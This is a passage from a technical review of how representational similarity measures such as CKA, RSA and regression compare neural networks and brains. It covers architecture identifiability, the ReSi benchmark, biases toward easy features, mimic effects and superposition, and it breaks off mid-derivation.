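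For neighboring layers in the trained models, this dependence averaged between 0.52 and 0.80. Removing one layer therefore typically changed the next layer's output by more than half its usual size. Kim and Lim also used CKA and their own measure to choose groups of layers to remove. The two criteria often agreed for Pythia models but disagreed for Amber-7B, so a high CKA isn't a reliable sign of weak dependence.

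CKA can stay high even when a model loses abilities. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that removing half of the layers from language models made their accuracy on science questions collapse, yet the remaining layers still had high CKA with the deep layers of the original models. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking layers by how much their removal affects accuracy, and reports that this gives better pruned models than existing methods.

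## Identifying the architecture of a hidden network

Public leaderboards such as Brain-Score rank artificial networks by how well they match recordings from the brain's visual system, and many researchers treat a high-ranking network as a better model of how the brain computes. Researchers can't test that inference on a real brain because nobody knows its architecture in enough detail. Han and colleagues therefore used an artificial network with a known architecture in place of the brain.

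Jonas and Kording (2017) set a precedent for this approach in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, an early computer chip that engineers understand completely. In one experiment, they disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and disabling any of the rest affected only some of the games. The transistors implement simple functions such as addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them is specific to Donkey Kong. The methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

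### Replacing the brain with a known network

Han and colleagues first scored a range of networks against recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the recordings almost equally well. In three of the four visual areas, the standard deviation of the scores across networks was between 0.016 and 0.023. In the fourth, V1, which is the first cortical area for vision, networks with built-in V1 properties did clearly better. The close scores in the other areas could mean that the architectures are equally good models of the cortex, or that the scoring method can't distinguish them.

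The experiment used six image classifiers. AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18 are convolutional, so they apply the same small filters across the whole image. CORnet-S adds recurrent connections, ViT-B/32 is a transformer, and MLP-Mixer-B/16 alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features. One network served as the hidden target, and all six were scored on how closely they matched it. The candidate with the target's architecture was trained from a different random seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where the candidate and target had identical weights.

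For each target layer, Han and colleagues sampled 3,000 units and recorded their responses to 3,200 images of synthetic objects. They compared these responses with the activations in each candidate's layers, using linear CKA and the neuron-by-neuron linear regression score common in neuroscience. Each candidate received the score of its best-matching layer.

These conditions were much easier than those in a real experiment. The correct architecture was among the candidates, the responses contained no noise, and the sample was large. Han and colleagues estimate that matching the coverage of typical single-neuron recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units per layer.

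Regression ranked the correct architecture first for most target layers, but it ranked a wrong one first for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, it ranked CORnet-S first. A researcher who trusted that ranking would wrongly conclude that the hidden network had recurrent connections. Even where the correct architecture ranked first, its lead over other candidates was sometimes not statistically significant.

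CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. Other architectures scored almost as high even when the target was MLP-Mixer and one candidate had the same weights. The margin was larger when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of a sample.

### The identifiability index

To measure how clearly the correct architecture stands out, Han and colleagues define an identifiability index:

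(score of the correct candidate − mean score of the others) / (score of the correct candidate + mean score of the others).

If the correct candidate scores 0.80 and the other five average 0.60, the index is 0.20/1.40, or about 0.14. An index of zero means that the correct candidate scores no better than the average of the others.

A positive index doesn't guarantee a correct identification. If the five wrong candidates scored 0.82, 0.55, 0.55, 0.54 and 0.54, their mean would still be 0.60 and the index 0.14, but a wrong architecture would rank first. The index measures average separation, so the rate of misidentification has to be computed from the rankings.

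The index rose with depth in all the architectures, so networks were easier to identify from late layers than from early ones. Synthetic objects, photographs from ImageNet (the collection used to train the networks) and photographs gathered from the web all gave higher values than images of texture and noise. This held even for early layers, although neuroscientists use texture and noise to study the corresponding early areas of the visual cortex. Web photographs gave values as high as ImageNet photographs or higher, so the test images need not come from the training distribution.

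Han and colleagues take this as a reason to use more natural images. But the texture set contained only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000, so the upward bias of ordinary CKA is larger for texture. With a candidate layer of 4,096 neurons, unrelated random data would score about 0.96 on 135 images, compared with 0.54 on 3,000. This bias inflates every candidate's score, which pushes the index toward zero. The small set would also make regression less accurate, because five-fold cross-validation leaves only 108 images for fitting. The comparison between ImageNet and web photographs doesn't have this problem, because it used 3,000 images of each.

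### Convolution or attention

In practice, no candidate will match the brain in every detail. Neuroscientists would be satisfied to learn something broader, such as whether the visual system works more like a convolutional network or a transformer, which uses attention to combine information from distant parts of an image. Han and colleagues therefore ran a harder test with 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers. The targets were VGG13, ResNet34 and ViT-L/16, and the candidates for each target excluded its own architecture. The table shows the number of target layers at which the two families' scores did not differ significantly.

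| Target | Family | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 7 | 1 |

CKA had done better than regression when an exact match was available, but it failed to separate the families at 15 layers, compared with 10 for regression. Scores varied so much within each family that the apparent winner could depend on which few networks a researcher included. The families' scores may overlap partly because some of the transformers, such as the three Swin networks, borrow design features from convolutional networks. Only four of the 14 transformers were plain vision transformers.

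Han and colleagues offer two readings of their results. The optimistic reading is that both measures identify architectures reasonably well under ideal conditions, and that more natural images and more recorded neurons should help. The pessimistic reading is that identification depends heavily on the target and the images, and that a difference as basic as convolution versus attention has little influence on the score. They also point out that AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet. If a correct model would score no higher than existing models, higher scores can't identify it. They conclude that researchers may have to establish the brain's architecture separately, with the standard experimental tools of neuroscience.

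The pessimistic reading is the better guide for brain research because no candidate network exactly matches the brain, though researchers still make the comparison. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) reports that the early and middle layers of convolutional networks and transformers predicted electrical activity recorded from the scalp almost equally well. Only transformers kept a good match in their deepest layers. The proposed explanation is a combination of self-attention and the tendency of convolutional classifiers to discard information. The study includes networks that vary either the training objective or the use of attention while holding the other fixed, which is a firmer basis for this explanation than a comparison between families.

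### Recovering the model behind noisy judgments

Han and colleagues left out measurement noise. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, added a realistic amount by simulating human behavior on a task in which people see three photographs and pick the odd one out. Their procedure, called model recovery, had four steps.

1. Take 20 vision networks. For each, fit a matrix W that transforms the activations X so that the inner products between images, XW(XW)ᵀ, best predict 4.5 million human choices.
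2. Turn these inner products into probabilities. If S is the table of inner products, the probability that image a is the odd one out is proportional to exp(S_bc / T), where b and c are the other two images. Adjust T until the simulated choices are as variable as those of people, who agree with the majority of other participants 67.8 per cent of the time.
3. Generate artificial choices from one of the fitted networks.
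4. Fit all 20 networks to the artificial choices from scratch, and check whether the network that generated them predicts new choices best.

Guessing would identify the right architecture 5 per cent of the time. The recovery rate stayed below 20 per cent with a few thousand simulated trials and below 50 per cent with 100,000. It then leveled off, and was still below 80 per cent with 4.2 million.

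The errors were systematic. A version of CLIP (a model that learns from images and their captions) was often identified as the source when another network had generated the data. Recovery didn't improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to its top 500 principal components, so differences in the number of fitted parameters were not the cause. Networks were harder to recover if fitting them to human judgments had greatly changed the distances between images, or if their fitted representations varied along many dimensions. This makes sense because the fitting in step 1 pulls all 20 networks toward the same human pattern, which makes them more alike.

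Avitan and Golan also tried less flexible fits. When W could only rescale individual neurons, or when they used no fitting, they could identify the source more reliably, but the networks predicted real human choices less well. With the most flexible fit, several networks came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly better than all the rest. A researcher who chose the fitting method by its predictive accuracy would therefore choose the one that is worst at telling networks apart.

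The 80 per cent figure applies to this task and these 20 networks. With ten more networks, recovery leveled off near 70 per cent. Deciding only whether the source was convolutional or a transformer was no easier, at 70.3 per cent. The numbers don't carry over to neural recordings, which contain a different kind of data. Real experiments are also harder because the true model is not among the candidates.

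### Better fit without better selection

Standard RSA, unlike regression, fits no weights to the data. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, found that which method is better at telling models apart depends on how the responses arise. They generated responses to 200 stimuli from a model with 20 features, then asked each method to choose between this model and a rival with 5 of the features replaced by new ones. Guessing would be right half the time. In the table, the first two RSA columns use correlation distance between stimuli and the last uses Euclidean distance.

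| How the responses arose | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman | RSA, Euclidean, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2% | 91.6% | 85.3% | – |
| Distances between stimuli, linear | 97.1% | 99.0% | 98.7% | 85.4% |
| Distances between stimuli, S-shaped | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 83.4% |

RSA beat regression significantly only in the last row, and only with correlation distance. Gao and colleagues had also used correlation distance to generate the responses in the last two rows, which probably favored the versions of RSA that used it. A researcher studying a brain doesn't know which distance, if any, is right.

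Features that had no effect on the responses still affected the methods' accuracy. Adding 40 independent features of this kind lowered regression's accuracy from 94.2 to 90.0 per cent but raised that of RSA with Pearson correlation from 91.6 to 98.5 per cent. When the original irrelevant features were strongly correlated with one another instead, RSA's accuracy fell to 76.1 per cent and regression's hardly changed. RSA includes every feature in its distances, whether or not the feature influences the responses.

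Gao and colleagues then simulated brain scans with 121 measurement points and tested a version of RSA that first fits the features to the responses. With little noise, fitting raised the correct model's correlation with the data from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap shrank slightly, from 0.034 to 0.031. More noise made the correct model harder to identify, and fitting then lowered accuracy from 72.8 to 67.6 per cent if the noise was correlated between neighboring measurement points. If the noise was independent, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. As in Avitan and Golan's study, fitting improved the match with the data but did not help to identify the model that generated them.

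However, flexibility doesn't always have this drawback. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) compared copies of one AlexNet trained from different seeds. They wanted a mapping that would align the same layer across copies while keeping different layers distinct. Linear regression aligned the middle layers only moderately well because of the activation function, the nonlinear step each neuron applies to its summed input. The copies were almost linearly related before this step but not after it.

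Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the activation function, fitted a linear map, and applied the function again. This mapping predicted the other copy better than regression did and also separated the layers better. It separated them better than both a strict method that pairs individual neurons and a very flexible seven-layer network, so a mapping can be too strict as well as too loose. The test compared layers of one architecture, so it doesn't show that the mapping would distinguish ResNet18 from CORnet-S. With real neurons, researchers would also have to approximate the activation function, and in the simulation an approximation improved prediction less than the exact function did.

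### Stimuli on which the models disagree

Two models that respond alike to ordinary images may respond quite differently to carefully chosen ones. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, developed a way to generate such images for RSA. Their candidates were six networks that shared the VGG-16 architecture but had trained on different tasks or data. For any set of face pairs, each network predicts how dissimilar the two faces in each pair should look. The method treats one network as the true source and calculates

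x = (match with a second copy of that network) − (match with the best rival).

It then adjusts the faces to raise the average of −e^(−10x) over all six networks, where x is the correct network's lead. If the correct network leads by 0.1, this term is −0.37, and if it trails by 0.1, the term is −2.72. The adjustment therefore concentrates on cases where the wrong network would lead. In simulations with known sources, the optimized faces identified the correct network more often than random faces did, especially when the data were noisy.

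Optimized faces also helped distinguish networks by how well they predicted human judgments. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, collected judgments from 864 people. When the faces were random, front-facing and synthetic, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than any other. When faces of this kind were optimized, two of the networks trained on synthetic faces predicted the judgments less well than the other four networks.

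The best network changed with the kind of face. When the synthetic faces varied in pose, the best two were a network trained to recover the 3D structure of a face from its image and one trained to compress and reconstruct photographs. On optimized photorealistic faces, networks trained to identify people or classify objects in photographs did best. Across all conditions, three networks tied for first. Optimized stimuli can reveal differences between networks that random stimuli miss, but researchers still have to decide which stimuli to judge the networks on.

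All six networks share an architecture, so these experiments tested only whether the method could identify how a network was trained. Han and colleagues suggest a similar approach for identifying architecture. A network with only local connections should show no interaction between distant parts of an image, whereas a densely connected one might, so researchers could use images with widely separated parts to distinguish the two.

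Unfamiliar stimuli can also expose a model that predicts well for the wrong reasons. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) used a simulated zebrafish whose neural circuit is fully known. A language model repeatedly rewrote code to find programs that predicted the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched moving patterns. The best programs predicted responses to familiar patterns better than standard forecasting methods did, but they failed on a new pattern, and their internal connections did not match the fish's circuit. When Lueckmann and colleagues gave the search a list of which connections existed, it recovered the correct signs and approximate strengths. This supports Han and colleagues' view that researchers need separate evidence about wiring, in addition to recorded activity.

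### Separating families of models

A broader test asks whether a measure gives higher scores to networks of the same family than to networks of different families. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models from six families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. All had trained on the same collection of images. One of their yardsticks, the contrastive ratio, has the same form as the identifiability index but compares average scores within and between families. Their main one was

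d′ = (mean score within families − mean score between families) / √(average of the two variances).

A d′ of 2 means that the two averages lie two standard deviations apart.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching (pairs individual neurons) | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

RSA and linear CKA did best, and the variants of CCA did worst. Among methods that fit one network to another, separation fell as the allowed mapping became more flexible. Wu and colleagues found a similar order when they tested how well each measure separated regions of the human visual cortex across four people. They left out the CCA variants because the large number of measurement points had inflated those variants' scores.

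These results are more favorable to CKA than Han and colleagues' test of convolution against attention. One reason may be that Wu and colleagues used narrower families. Their supervised convolutional family contained only versions of AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, and they put Swin networks in a separate family. They also generally used each model's last layer before the output, and Han and colleagues had found late layers the easiest to identify. Some pairs can still be hard to classify when the average separation is high. In *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier version of the study, a randomly chosen pair from the same family scored higher than a randomly chosen pair from different families 93 per cent of the time by RSA and 81 per cent by linear regression.

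Wu and colleagues also combined the measures into one network of similarities, which raised d′ to 12.42. Some of that increase is expected, because the procedure strengthens links between models that already share neighbors. The combined scores put convolutional networks trained without labels closer to transformers trained without labels than to convolutional networks trained with labels. Training can therefore affect similarity more than architecture does, and a hidden network that resembles a transformer may be convolutional.

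The earlier version acknowledges that the test relies on human intuition about which models belong together. If networks from different families have learned similar representations, a measure would score better on the test by wrongly rating them as dissimilar.

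## Networks trained to learn known features

Experimenters can also control what networks learn by training some on images with a planted cue that reveals the correct label and others on images without it. They can then check whether a similarity measure groups together the networks that were trained the same way. ReSi, which Klabunde and colleagues published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, is the broadest set of such tests. It applies 24 measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets. Seven architectures are image classifiers (ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers) and three are language models (BERT, its variant ALBERT, and SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters). The other four are graph networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, for example sorting papers by topic in a citation network.

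### The six tests in ReSi

In three of the tests, Klabunde and colleagues used training to create a single known difference between groups of five networks. A measure passes if it rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups.

| What differs between groups | Images | Text (BERT) | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of random training labels | 0, 50 or 75% | 0, 75 or 100% | 0, 25 or 100% |
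| Reliability of a planted shortcut | A colored dot that gives away the class in 0, 75 or 100% of images | An extra token that gives away the class at the base rate, or in 84–89% or 100% of sentences | A label added to each item's data, correct for 0, 50 or 100% of items |
| Augmentation (distortion of the training data) | Three strengths of random noise | Words replaced, swapped, deleted or inserted | 0, 20 or 80% of links dropped in each training round |

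The researchers checked that the groups behaved differently. For example, they tested whether networks relied on the shortcut by showing them images whose dots had random colors. Networks that had learned to use the dots lost accuracy. They discarded groups whose accuracies were too similar, and took almost all representations from the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the predictions they had checked.

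Two other tests use ten copies of a network that differ only in random seed, which gives 45 pairs. The first test is whether less similar pairs differ more in accuracy, and the second is whether they differ more in their individual predictions.

The sixth test compares layers within one network. For layers i ≤ j < k ≤ l, layers j and k should be at least as similar as layers i and l. Skip connections could break this rule by carrying information around a layer, so Klabunde and colleagues read activations only at points that no skip connection bypasses.

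For the three group tests, the main score is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is calculated as follows.

1. Mark every pair of networks as coming from the same group or from different groups.
2. Sort the pairs from most to least similar.
3. Go down the list and, at each same-group pair, note what fraction of the pairs so far come from the same group. The average of these fractions is approximately the score.

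A perfect measure scores 1. Three groups of five networks give 105 pairs, of which 30 are same-group pairs, so a measure that assigned similarities at random would score about 0.29. With two groups, it would score 0.44. The prediction and layer tests use a rank correlation, which is 0 at chance.

### No measure wins throughout

Klabunde and colleagues ranked the measures for every combination of test, dataset and architecture. The table gives the positions of eight measures by median rank.

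| Measure | Language | Vision | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 1st | 8th | 11th |
| Distance correlation | 2nd | 2nd | 3rd |
| RSA | 5th | 13th | 2nd |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 7th | 6th | 10th |
| SVCCA | 8th | 22nd | 19th |
| Jaccard similarity | 12th | 1st | 7th |
| Linear regression | 13th | 10th | 14th |
| PWCCA | 17th | 16th | 22nd |

No measure ranked first in more than one domain. Jaccard similarity ranked first for vision. It finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in each of the two representations, then divides the number of neighbors the two lists share by the number that appear in either list. A related measure that also compares neighbors ranked first for graphs.

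Distance correlation was the most consistent measure, although Klabunde and colleagues don't highlight this. It centers each network's table of distances between inputs and takes the cosine between the two tables. With squared distances, this would be exactly linear CKA. A few inputs that lie far from the rest can dominate CKA, and using plain distances gives them less weight, which may explain the steadier results.

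Small choices in how a measure is computed also affected its rank. Without the step that scales both representations to the same size, Procrustes distance rose from 10th to 5th on graphs but fell from 6th to 11th on images.

CKA ranked first for language, but that doesn't mean it passed every language test. The table below shows its scores for one network in each domain.

| Test | BERT, film-review sentences | ResNet18, photographs | GraphSAGE, image-sharing network | Chance |
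|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Difference in predicted probabilities | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Random labels | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Augmentation | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.29 (BERT: 0.44) |
| Layer order | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0 |

CKA barely separated the BERT models by how much they relied on the shortcut. The best of the 24 measures were all based on neighbors, and even they reached only 0.64. The shortcut test was almost too easy on images, where CKA separated the groups perfectly in 11 of 14 combinations of architecture and dataset, and many other measures did about as well.

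### What the group tests assume

The random-label test relies on the doubtful assumption that networks that memorized random labels resemble one another. In the graph experiments, each network received its own set of random labels, so networks in the same group had memorized different things. A measure that correctly detects differences among memorizing networks, like those Morcos and colleagues found, would score lower on this test.

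For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, CKA scored 0.45 and Procrustes 0.42, while a measure called magnitude difference scored a perfect 1.00. Such a high score can be misleading. Magnitude difference compares only the length of each network's average activation vector, which doesn't capture which inputs the network treats alike. It can therefore distinguish networks trained under different conditions, but it can't show whether they learned the same features.

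Some low scores may also be correct. In Cora, a small citation network, the added labels had little effect on accuracy, probably because the neural networks could classify the papers without them. If neural networks ignore a shortcut, their representations need not differ. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a neural network learns.

The accuracy test is also noisy because its 45 pairs come from only ten networks and so are not independent. On one set of photographs, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences ranged from −0.26 to 0.36 across seven architectures. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from −0.20 to 0.90. Small gaps between measures on this test are therefore weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

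### New measures on the same benchmark

*From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, May 2026) uses ReSi to test several new variants of CKA and distance correlation. It starts from a way to convert CKA's centered table of inner products, K, into a table of probabilities.

1. Multiply K by a constant α, small enough that no entry is larger than 1/n in size, where n is the number of inputs.
2. Add 1/n to every entry. No entry is now negative, and each row sums to 1.
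3. Read each row as the chances of moving from one input to each of the others in a random walk.

CKA computed from this new table is unchanged, because centering removes the added constant and the cosine doesn't depend on α. But the table can now be multiplied by itself to describe a two-step walk, which gives a variant called multi-scale CKA. Khandaita and Gerken average the two-step score with the ordinary one, which gets twice the weight.

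The second step squares the table. The rows and columns of K sum to zero, so the cross terms vanish, leaving 1/n in every entry plus α²K². The eigenvalues of K² are the squares of those of K, so two-step CKA gives large principal components even more weight than ordinary CKA does and can't correct its neglect of small ones. In the earlier example of two representations that share only their largest component, the second step raises the score from 0.92 to 0.999.

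A second variant, AD-CKA, multiplies the tables of several layers together into one table for the whole network, which favors patterns that persist from layer to layer. Khandaita and Gerken report that AD-CKA achieved the best results on the benchmark for several language and vision tests. On film-review sentences, for example, its correlation with accuracy differences for BERT was 0.43, compared with −0.06 for CKA. But it did not bring a similar gain on MNLI, a dataset in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another.

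| Network | CKA, film reviews | AD-CKA, film reviews | CKA, MNLI | AD-CKA, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.06 | 0.43 | 0.18 | −0.09 |
| ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

AD-CKA beat CKA in only two of these six cases. Khandaita and Gerken also chose different layers for different tests. For BERT, they combined five layers spread through the network to predict accuracy differences, but only the last two to predict output differences. They describe these as the most effective choices for each test, which gives the new measures an advantage over those that always use the last layer.

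On the BERT shortcut test, multi-scale CKA scored 1.00 and linear CKA scored 0.38. The second step probably didn't cause this difference, because two thirds of the multi-scale score is ordinary CKA.

Khandaita and Gerken added seven scores to this test, including one for CKA with a radial basis function kernel. All seven were at least 0.96, while none of the 24 scores from the original benchmark exceeded 0.64. This gap is more likely to come from a difference in how Khandaita and Gerken ran the test than from all seven measures being better.

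The evidence for AD-CKA is stronger on the challenge set that Ding and colleagues built from smaller BERT models. With all eight layers, AD-CKA's rank correlation with differences in accuracy was 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning, compared with 0.23 and 0.12 for CKA. AD-CKA still left most of the variation in accuracy unexplained. On graphs, the new measures gave mixed results.

### Easy features take up more variance

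ReSi controls which cues are available in training, but not how strongly a network represents them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied this directly in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small four-layer networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to output two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The remaining inputs were noise.

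The networks learned both features perfectly, as tested on new data, and the two features mattered equally to the task. To measure how strongly a network represented a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations of the network's last hidden layer from the feature's value, then calculated the share of variance explained. The two features were statistically independent, so their shares could not overlap.

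The easy feature accounted for far more of the variance than the hard one. The first two principal components split the inputs into two clusters by the easy feature alone. When the researchers kept only these two components, the network's output was still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. The network needed at least four components to do better on the hard feature.

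Easy features account for more variance in the network's representations partly because networks learn them first. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap in variance between the two features narrowed but did not close.

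Another reason is that a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. It might represent combinations of the four inputs rather than the final answer. The researchers therefore measured the variance explained by all possible patterns of the relevant inputs, which covers any such method. A large gap remained when the features were trained simultaneously, but it disappeared when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

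Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because a binary feature's variance depends on how often it is present. A feature present in half of the inputs has a variance of 0.25, while one present in a tenth has a variance of 0.09, so the rarer feature would explain less even if both features changed the activations by the same amount.

The bias toward easy features is common but not universal. Transformers also showed it, and they gave more variance to features they had to output earlier. Convolutional networks without skip connections represented color, the easiest feature, more strongly than shape. ResNets also learned color first, but they represented shape more strongly when each image contained one object. In a task with three objects, they favored color and texture. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimizer with dropout, which randomly switches off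 neurons during training, could produce a slight bias toward the hard feature.

### How this misleads RSA

RSA and CKA respond most to the features that account for the most variance. Suppose three networks, A, B and C, each represent two independent features, an easy one with 90 per cent of the variance and a hard one with 10 per cent. A and B share only the easy feature, while A and C share only the hard one. Linear CKA is then 81/82, or about 0.99, for A and B, but 1/82, or about 0.01, for A and C.

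Lampinen and colleagues found a similar distortion in trained networks. They trained networks on different pairs of features, with five seeds per pair, and compared them using RSA. Some networks looked more similar to networks trained on entirely different features than to others trained on the same ones. If RSA tracked shared tasks, networks trained on the same two features would look most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distance.

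These RSA scores may be accurate, since networks may compute the same hard feature through different intermediate steps, in which case their representations do differ. This is a fair defense of using RSA to describe geometry, but not of using it to infer that two systems perform the same task.

### Presence and variance

Researchers test whether a network represents a feature by predicting the feature from the activations, and they measure how much variance the feature accounts for by predicting the activations from the feature. The hard feature in these experiments can be predicted very well from the activations but accounts for little of their variance. A similarity score weighted by variance mostly reflects the second measurement, so two networks can score high without sharing all their important features, or score low while still sharing some.

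Neither regression shows that the network uses the feature. To test whether one of their networks did, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between its activations with and without a feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This reversed the network's answers about that feature. Only extremely large changes also affected its answers about the other feature. Reversing the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the easy one. The hard feature was no less important to the output despite its low variance, which may have made it easier to disrupt.

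Variance still affects later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' representations, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied much more on the easy feature. A measure that weights features by variance may therefore help predict what another system will learn from a representation, even though it is a poor guide to what the original network computes.

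*Representation biases*, a 2025 follow-up by Lampinen and colleagues, applies the argument to neuroscience and adds the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting them. The intermediate values need not resemble the original data in any obvious way, yet the decrypted answer is correct. The example proves that a system's internal values need not visibly reflect what it computes, but not that brains or ordinary trained networks work like this.

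### Features that coincide in the test inputs

RSA can also give a high score to networks that share no features, if the features they use coincide in the test inputs. For example, if a test set contains only red circles and blue squares, a network that responds only to color and one that responds only to shape will divide the images into the same two groups. Their distance tables will be identical, so RSA will give a perfect score. If the set contained large and equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares, the score would fall to about zero.

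Partial overlap can also raise the similarity score. If color and shape agree in 90 per cent of the images, and each color and shape is equally common, the correlation between the two features is 0.8. Linear CKA and RSA then both give about 0.64 (0.8²) for two networks that have only the test set in common.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They show that confounded stimuli can produce high RSA scores between systems known to work differently, and that scores can change substantially with the test stimuli. A mimic effect can occur even when each network represents only one feature. This makes it a different problem from the bias toward easy features, which can occur even when all the features are independent.

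The corrections for chance similarity described earlier would not remove a mimic effect. Shuffling the inputs of one network breaks the link between color and shape, so the shuffled scores fall and the unshuffled score still looks significant. Debiasing doesn't help either, because the two tables match on those inputs.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing test inputs in which the features vary independently. Lampinen and colleagues built their datasets this way, and ReSi's shortcut test similarly adds randomly colored dots to the test images. If the dot colors had always matched the correct class, networks that relied on the dots and networks that recognized the objects would both have grouped the images by class, and could have looked alike. This is harder to do with natural photographs or text, because researchers can only separate features they have already thought of.

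## Known features packed into fewer neurons

Experimenters who train networks on chosen cues can't be sure which features the networks learn. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by computing activations directly from a list of features. They found that linear CKA can give two networks with identical features a lower similarity score than two networks that share only some features.

### Superposition and compressed sensing

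A network is in superposition when it encodes more features than it has neurons. In the earlier formula y = Az, the n features in z outnumber the m neurons in y. (In this section, n counts features rather than inputs.) Each column of A is one feature's direction in activation space. At most m directions can be perpendicular to one another in m dimensions, so some of the n directions must overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this kind of packing in small trained networks.

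Features packed into fewer neurons can still be recovered if few of them are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one neuron and two on-off features, stored as y = z₁ − z₂. An activation of 1 means the first feature is present, −1 means the second, and 0 means neither or both. If each feature independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, both occur in one input in 10,000, so a decoder that treats positive and negative activations separately is almost always right. But the best linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

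Compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, gives two conditions that together allow exact recovery. At most k of the n features are active in any input, and A roughly preserves the distances between such sparse lists. An algorithm that searches for a sparse list consistent with the activations can then recover every feature. Random matrices meet the second condition with high probability if m is at least some constant times k ln(n/k). With 1,000 features and ten active at once, k ln(n/k) is about 46. The exact constant is unknown, so Liu and colleagues use k ln(n/k) as a unit of width rather than a strict threshold. A single linear readout needs far more neurons, because the width it requires grows almost with the square of k.

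The condition on A matters as well as the number of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe three features stored in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero. An input with all three features at equal strength therefore produces the same activations as an input with none, so no decoder can distinguish the two.

### What CKA compares

Suppose two networks encode the same features with different packing matrices, A and B. Let G = AᵀA and H = BᵀB. Each is a Gram matrix, an n × n table of inner products between feature directions. Its diagonal shows how strongly the network stores each feature, and its other entries show which features interfere.

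Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated and have zero mean and equal variance, which we can set to 1. They then work out linear CKA for a large number of inputs, d.

1. The inner product of inputs i and j is zᵢᵀGzⱼ in the first network and zᵢᵀHzⱼ in the second.
2. The numerator of CKA multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, which gives Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢᵀG zⱼzⱼᵀ H zᵢ.
3. Because the features are uncorrelated, the sum of zⱼzⱼᵀ over all inputs approaches d times the identity matrix. Summing over i in the same way turns the numerator into d² tr(GH), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.
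4. The two terms in the denominator simplify in the same way, and d² cancels.

The result is

CKA → tr(GH) / √(tr(G²) tr(H²)),

the cosine between the two Gram matrices. RSA has the same limit in the version that Liu and colleagues analyze, which correlates inner products instead of distances. The feature values have dropped out of the formula. Both networks encode the same features, so any score below 1 reflects a difference in packing alone.

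To predict an actual score, suppose that every entry of A and B is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

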